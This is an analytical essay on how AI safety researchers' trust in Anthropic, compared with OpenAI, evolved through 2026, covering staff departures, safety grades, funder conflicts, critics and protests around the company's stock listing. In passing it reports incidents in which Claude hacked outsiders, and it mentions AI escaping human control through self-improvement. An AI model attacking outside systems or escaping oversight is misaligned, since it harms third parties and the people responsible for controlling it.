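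The OpenAI crisis may have led people in the safety community to shift their trust from OpenAI to Anthropic, which later lost it. Or much of the community may never have trusted any company racing to build advanced AI. Both could be true of different people. Nobody seems to have asked safety researchers the same question about Anthropic before and after November 2023, so the evidence is mostly about where people went to work, how outsiders graded the companies, who funded what, and what people wrote.

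### Staff who left OpenAI

The best-known move from OpenAI to Anthropic came six months after Altman's return. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work. He said publicly that safety had come second to new products at OpenAI, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time.

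Those reasons don't include the board crisis, during which Leike had called on the directors to resign. The crisis may still have mattered indirectly. Sutskever lost his board seat in the deal that brought Altman back, which probably didn't help his and Leike's team in arguments over computing power.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, also moved to Anthropic, in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. He left Anthropic about six months later. His move is weak evidence that anyone's trust had shifted.

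Others who lost faith in OpenAI did not choose Anthropic. Sutskever started his own company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. He is now one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

Some people had also preferred Anthropic before the crisis. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes choosing between a job there and a two-month contract on OpenAI's governance team, sometime between October 2022 and May 2023. He was leaning towards OpenAI until an Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov wrote this from memory three years later, and he warns that it is one junior employee's experience. But it was the co-founder who persuaded him, and Anthropic had not yet announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

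Staff kept joining Anthropic long after the crisis. Joe Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019 and led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A move like his may be an endorsement, but safety researchers also join companies they think are dangerous in order to make them less so.

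So the staff moves support a modest version of the first explanation. People who cared about safety found OpenAI a worse place to work in 2024, and Anthropic was the obvious alternative for anyone who wanted access to the most capable models. Most of them already knew people at Anthropic.

### Grades and forum opinion

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to slow AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the companies. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic came top with a C, while OpenAI got a D+. In July 2025 Anthropic came top again with a C+, against a C for OpenAI, and also led on governance and accountability, the category that includes a company's legal structure. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent smarter-than-human AI from causing a catastrophe.

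The index began a year after the OpenAI crisis, so it can't show whether the crisis changed anyone's mind. The graders also work largely from published documents and the companies' own answers, so the index is a better guide to what a company has promised than to how it would behave under pressure. Even the highest grade, a C+, isn't necessarily a reason to rely on a company.

Forum posts give a similar impression. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum complained that Anthropic had become evasive about its links to effective altruism, but still took it for granted that many people regarded it as the most responsible of the leading AI companies. Another forum writer guessed that a dollar spent by Anthropic did 75 units of harm for every 100 done by a dollar spent by an average AI company. He thought that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) was a bit less likely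 to kill everyone if Anthropic controlled it. But he also thought there was a substantial chance, below half, that Anthropic had the worst effects of any company, because its attention to safety might persuade governments that they didn't need to regulate.

That is one person's guess, and the people who post on these forums are not a random sample of the community. But it does show why a question like "do you trust Anthropic?" gets muddled answers, since somebody can trust the company more than its competitors and still wish it did not exist.

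### Investors who also fund safety groups

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, and both fund safety organisations. This worried a few people on the forums for years, and in September 2026 the concern reached a much larger audience.

That month Amodei proposed that AI companies admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's, and Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kevin Bass, who writes a Substack newsletter, then argued in a post that METR was not independent. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, without having checked its claims.

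Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic stock helps to fund his foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which both support METR. In his account, METR then reviews Anthropic favourably, and the reviews raise the value of the stock. He added that the same money pays for journalism about AI doom through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he called for a Congressional investigation.

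Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and later put the donated holding at no more than 0.8 percent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that would be worth up to $7.7 billion. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic by name. If the stake is near the upper limit, how much the couple can give away depends heavily on Anthropic's stock price.

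Moskovitz replied, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it a lot of free access to their models. It also says nobody has ever paid it for an assessment that names a company.

Moskovitz's reply addresses the idea that he is getting richer, but a foundation can also have a stake in a company's success. Berger's is about which legal entity holds the stock. METR's is the most useful because it concerns the evaluator's own conduct, though it doesn't cover money from a funder who holds Anthropic stock. Bass seems to have traced the money and inferred bias from it. To show bias, he would need an example of METR softening a finding.

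METR's published work suggests that it did not come to rely on Anthropic. In the autumn it reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, which was what Anthropic's critics were worried about. According to Mowshowitz, METR also questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

A subtler worry is that funders influence who does the evaluating and what people feel able to say. One forum writer thought that Open Philanthropy had become quite relaxed about criticism of OpenAI after the crisis, because it had no relationship left there to protect, but that criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky for anyone who wanted a grant. The writer thought people could safely mix praise with criticism, but not tell Anthropic that it was harming the world and should stop. If that is right,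 the crisis made OpenAI safe to criticise and left the community's funders closer to Anthropic.

This is an impression of how a funder behaves, and a disappointed applicant might get it wrong. The Future of Life Institute is a counterexample to any simple version of the claim. Tallinn co-founded the institute and led Anthropic's first funding round, yet the institute's leaders have publicly attacked Anthropic.

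Tallinn has also been accused of helping to start a dangerous company. In a LessWrong exchange, he replied that the founders could certainly have set up the company just as easily without his and Moskovitz's money. He agreed that uncertainty about whether such investments do good or harm is a recurring problem. If the money was easy to replace, he bears less blame for what Anthropic became, but his investment probably also gave him less influence than safety-minded investors might have hoped.

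### People who never trusted any company in the race

Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Anthropic delenda est* (the title adapts a Roman senator's call to destroy Carthage), she responds to people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. She calls it "the most insidious AI company". She argues that it does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and a harm of its own by popularising the idea that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it.

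She would still object if the trust were improved, because she thinks it is wrong for anybody to try to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus that it is safe and the public's consent. Trustees chosen by other trustees can't provide either, even if stockholders can never overrule them.

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, disagreed with someone on LessWrong who regarded Anthropic as a good bet. He asked what difference there was between being killed by OpenAI's AI and being killed by Anthropic's, and what good it would do if Anthropic's came a bit earlier. He also rejected the premise that such AI is coming whatever people do. He thinks the companies could not continue if everyone knew what many LessWrong readers know.

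Defenders reply that a careful company is less likely to build something that kills everyone. Samin and Elmore can accept that and still object, because a careful company that competes also makes the race faster. Whether joining the race reduces the risk can depend on small differences, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if Anthropic stays out. If it joins, it wins half the time, and its AI carries five percentage points less risk than a competitor's, but the extra competition adds three points whoever wins. The risk is then 33 percent if a competitor wins and 28 percent if Anthropic does, which averages 30.5 percent, slightly worse than if Anthropic had stayed out. If the competition adds only two points, the average is 29.5 percent and joining helped. Nobody can measure either quantity anywhere near that precisely.

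Other sceptics based their doubts on Anthropic's governance. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the trust and the board were weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and pointed to a director, elected by the trust, who had no visible interest in catastrophic risk. It also argued that Anthropic had no workable account of how it would decide to stop scaling up its models, and that fundraising and competition drove its decisions in practice. The post alleged that Anthropic had put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after people criticised OpenAI for something similar. An Anthropic co-founder said publicly that the agreements had been ambiguous, but former employees cited in the post disputed that.

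The severance agreements are the most telling part because former employees who can't criticise the company can't warn outsiders about it. The rest overlaps with criticism AI Lab Watch had been making since 2024, and the later appointment of trustees and directors with little background in AI safety did not weaken that criticism.

Some researchers distrusted Anthropic for reasons largely unrelated to extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in early 2026 that Anthropic had always fallen short at preventing harm, because its first safety policy concentrated on possible future catastrophes instead of the harm chatbots were already doing. Cybersecurity researchers had reported that people used Claude for fraud and in attempts to create malware. Khlaaf isn't part of the safety community in the sense used here, and her complaint is partly about that community's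 priorities.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on social media that he was resigning. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) quotes him as accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), he said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies and that both cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

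Anthropic told the press that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Citing the policy was awkward because Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause from it seven months earlier.

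Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, answered more frankly, speaking for himself. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes him saying "Jacob is correct here" about what staff believe. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

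Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger and the lack of a plan, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Hubinger trusts his colleagues' intentions. Coxon had seen the same colleagues and thought the race would determine what they did. His resignation is better evidence of lost trust than most outside criticism, because he had chosen to work at Anthropic and knew something about how it operated. But he is only one person out of a staff of more than 5,000, and he was as critical of OpenAI as of Anthropic.

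Amodei responded within days with his essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. Critics were divided over whether to welcome it. Experts told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight at a time when they needed money from the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also drew attention away from harms such as the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). A company could believe its own warnings and also want its listing to succeed.

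### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

The next argument began when someone leaked to the press a draft federal law on AI safety that Anthropic had sent to a few Congressional offices. The draft would have overridden significant parts of the states' AI laws. In return, it would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

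Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that the company still wanted Congress to override state laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. He said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accepted that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, not everything it would ideally want. But he took this one as a sign that Anthropic was roughly content with a compromise he found unacceptable, and he doubted that the bill was better than passing nothing.

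Nathan Calvin put the bill last among his nine criticisms of Anthropic, which also included the policy rewrite. Four were about speed: an in-house chip team, computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Anthropic's statement that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of its AI development tasks. Another concerned a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had written that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and were not evidence that Claude had bad goals, but later retreated from that position. Calvin also objected to the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

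In a long reply, Amodei thanked Calvin and said that something would be wrong if nobody criticised a company of Anthropic's size every day. He regarded the four items about speed as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better, and said that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

He then gave his own list of costly decisions, including the clash with the Pentagon. The company had also supported SB 53, a California law that makes AI developers disclose their safety practices, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had strictly limited what its models will say about biology, after worrying test results and attempts at misuse. It had delayed a powerful model called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given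 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

These are real sacrifices, and few of Anthropic's competitors could produce a similar list. But Calvin's items about speed are harder to dismiss than Amodei suggests. Anthropic signed its computing deals before Amodei called for a slower pace, and the deals commit the company to spending for years afterwards. People who think the danger comes from the speed of AI development see the ordinary business of a leading AI company as the problem.

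Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought it could probably make advanced AI safe if that mainly takes competence and good intentions, but that if the problem is much harder, the outlook was grim whoever was in charge.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a short public letter titled *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could put AI beyond human control and concentrate power, yet "races to build it first". They say the company relies on its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public, though it has "quietly weakened" its commitments and lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a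 safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's announcement also said Anthropic warned the public about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, made the same charge and urged investors to think before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

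The charge about self-improvement is the best supported. Anthropic warns about self-improvement, and it also says that Claude leads a growing part of its own development. Whether Anthropic is racing "to build it first" depends on how one interprets Amodei's promise to go more slowly.

Anthropic weakened its policy openly when it dropped its pledge to pause. It published the new version, and co-founder Jared Kaplan defended it in an interview with TIME, denying that it was a U-turn. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

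The record on regulation is also mixed. The centre accused Anthropic of resisting New York's RAISE Act, the AEGIS Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Exame points out that Anthropic proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company never formally endorsed it. The centre explains Anthropic's support for SB 53 by arguing that the company backs rules it already meets and resists rules that would limit its plans. Amodei's claim that he wanted a stronger SB 53 is evidence against this explanation, and the leaked bill is evidence for it.

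The National reported at least 80 signatories on the day of the release, and the statement's website lists 92. On a rough count, about a quarter of them work on catastrophic risk from AI. The others include novelists, mathematicians, legal scholars, open-source developers and a former prime minister of Nepal. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who both want AI development to go faster, also signed, as did Oliver Hart, the economist who helped coin the term "amoral drift".

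This list is poor evidence that the safety community has changed its mind. Many of the safety signatories belong to groups that opposed the race long before Anthropic changed its policy, such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Elmore and Samin both signed. Verdon never wanted caution, so his signature can't show that he has lost confidence in Anthropic's caution. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

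Hendrycks said that some organisations privately agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. If he is right, the list of signatories understates the number of critics. His account is consistent with the forum writer's impression of which criticism funders tolerate, but he was promoting the statement and did not name the organisations. No signatory listed METR or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation. Some critics of Anthropic had a different reason for not signing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, told Gizmodo that he found the text too strong.

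The statement does not mention the trust. Three years earlier, people had asked whether investors would force Anthropic's leaders to abandon their principles, but the signatories objected to decisions that the leaders themselves had made and defended. The terms of the listing would do little to reassure anyone who accepts the complaint, because they protect the founders from everyone except the trustees and the company's employees.

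Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The next day, more than 100 people, including Coxon, gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety and remained true to that vision.

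Adler's remark is the strongest evidence that the safety community's mood had changed, but it is a second-hand report of the opinions of people he knows, who are likely to share his own. Nolan's more cautious account, in which "some prominent figures" in a once-sympathetic field broke with Anthropic, is probably closer to the truth. Many people who care about catastrophic risk still rely on Anthropic in the sense that they work there.

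Amodei addressed the same worries on the day of the listing. Before ringing the opening bell, he said an "obsession with safety" had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He also promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. In an interview that day, he compared AI's recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. He said Anthropic might drive at only 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building the model properly, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

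Ninety is still 50% faster than sixty. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed, but the finding mostly covers the months before his promise, so it can't show that he has broken it. The evaluators inside the company are best placed to find out whether he has, so the dispute over who pays them is likely to continue.
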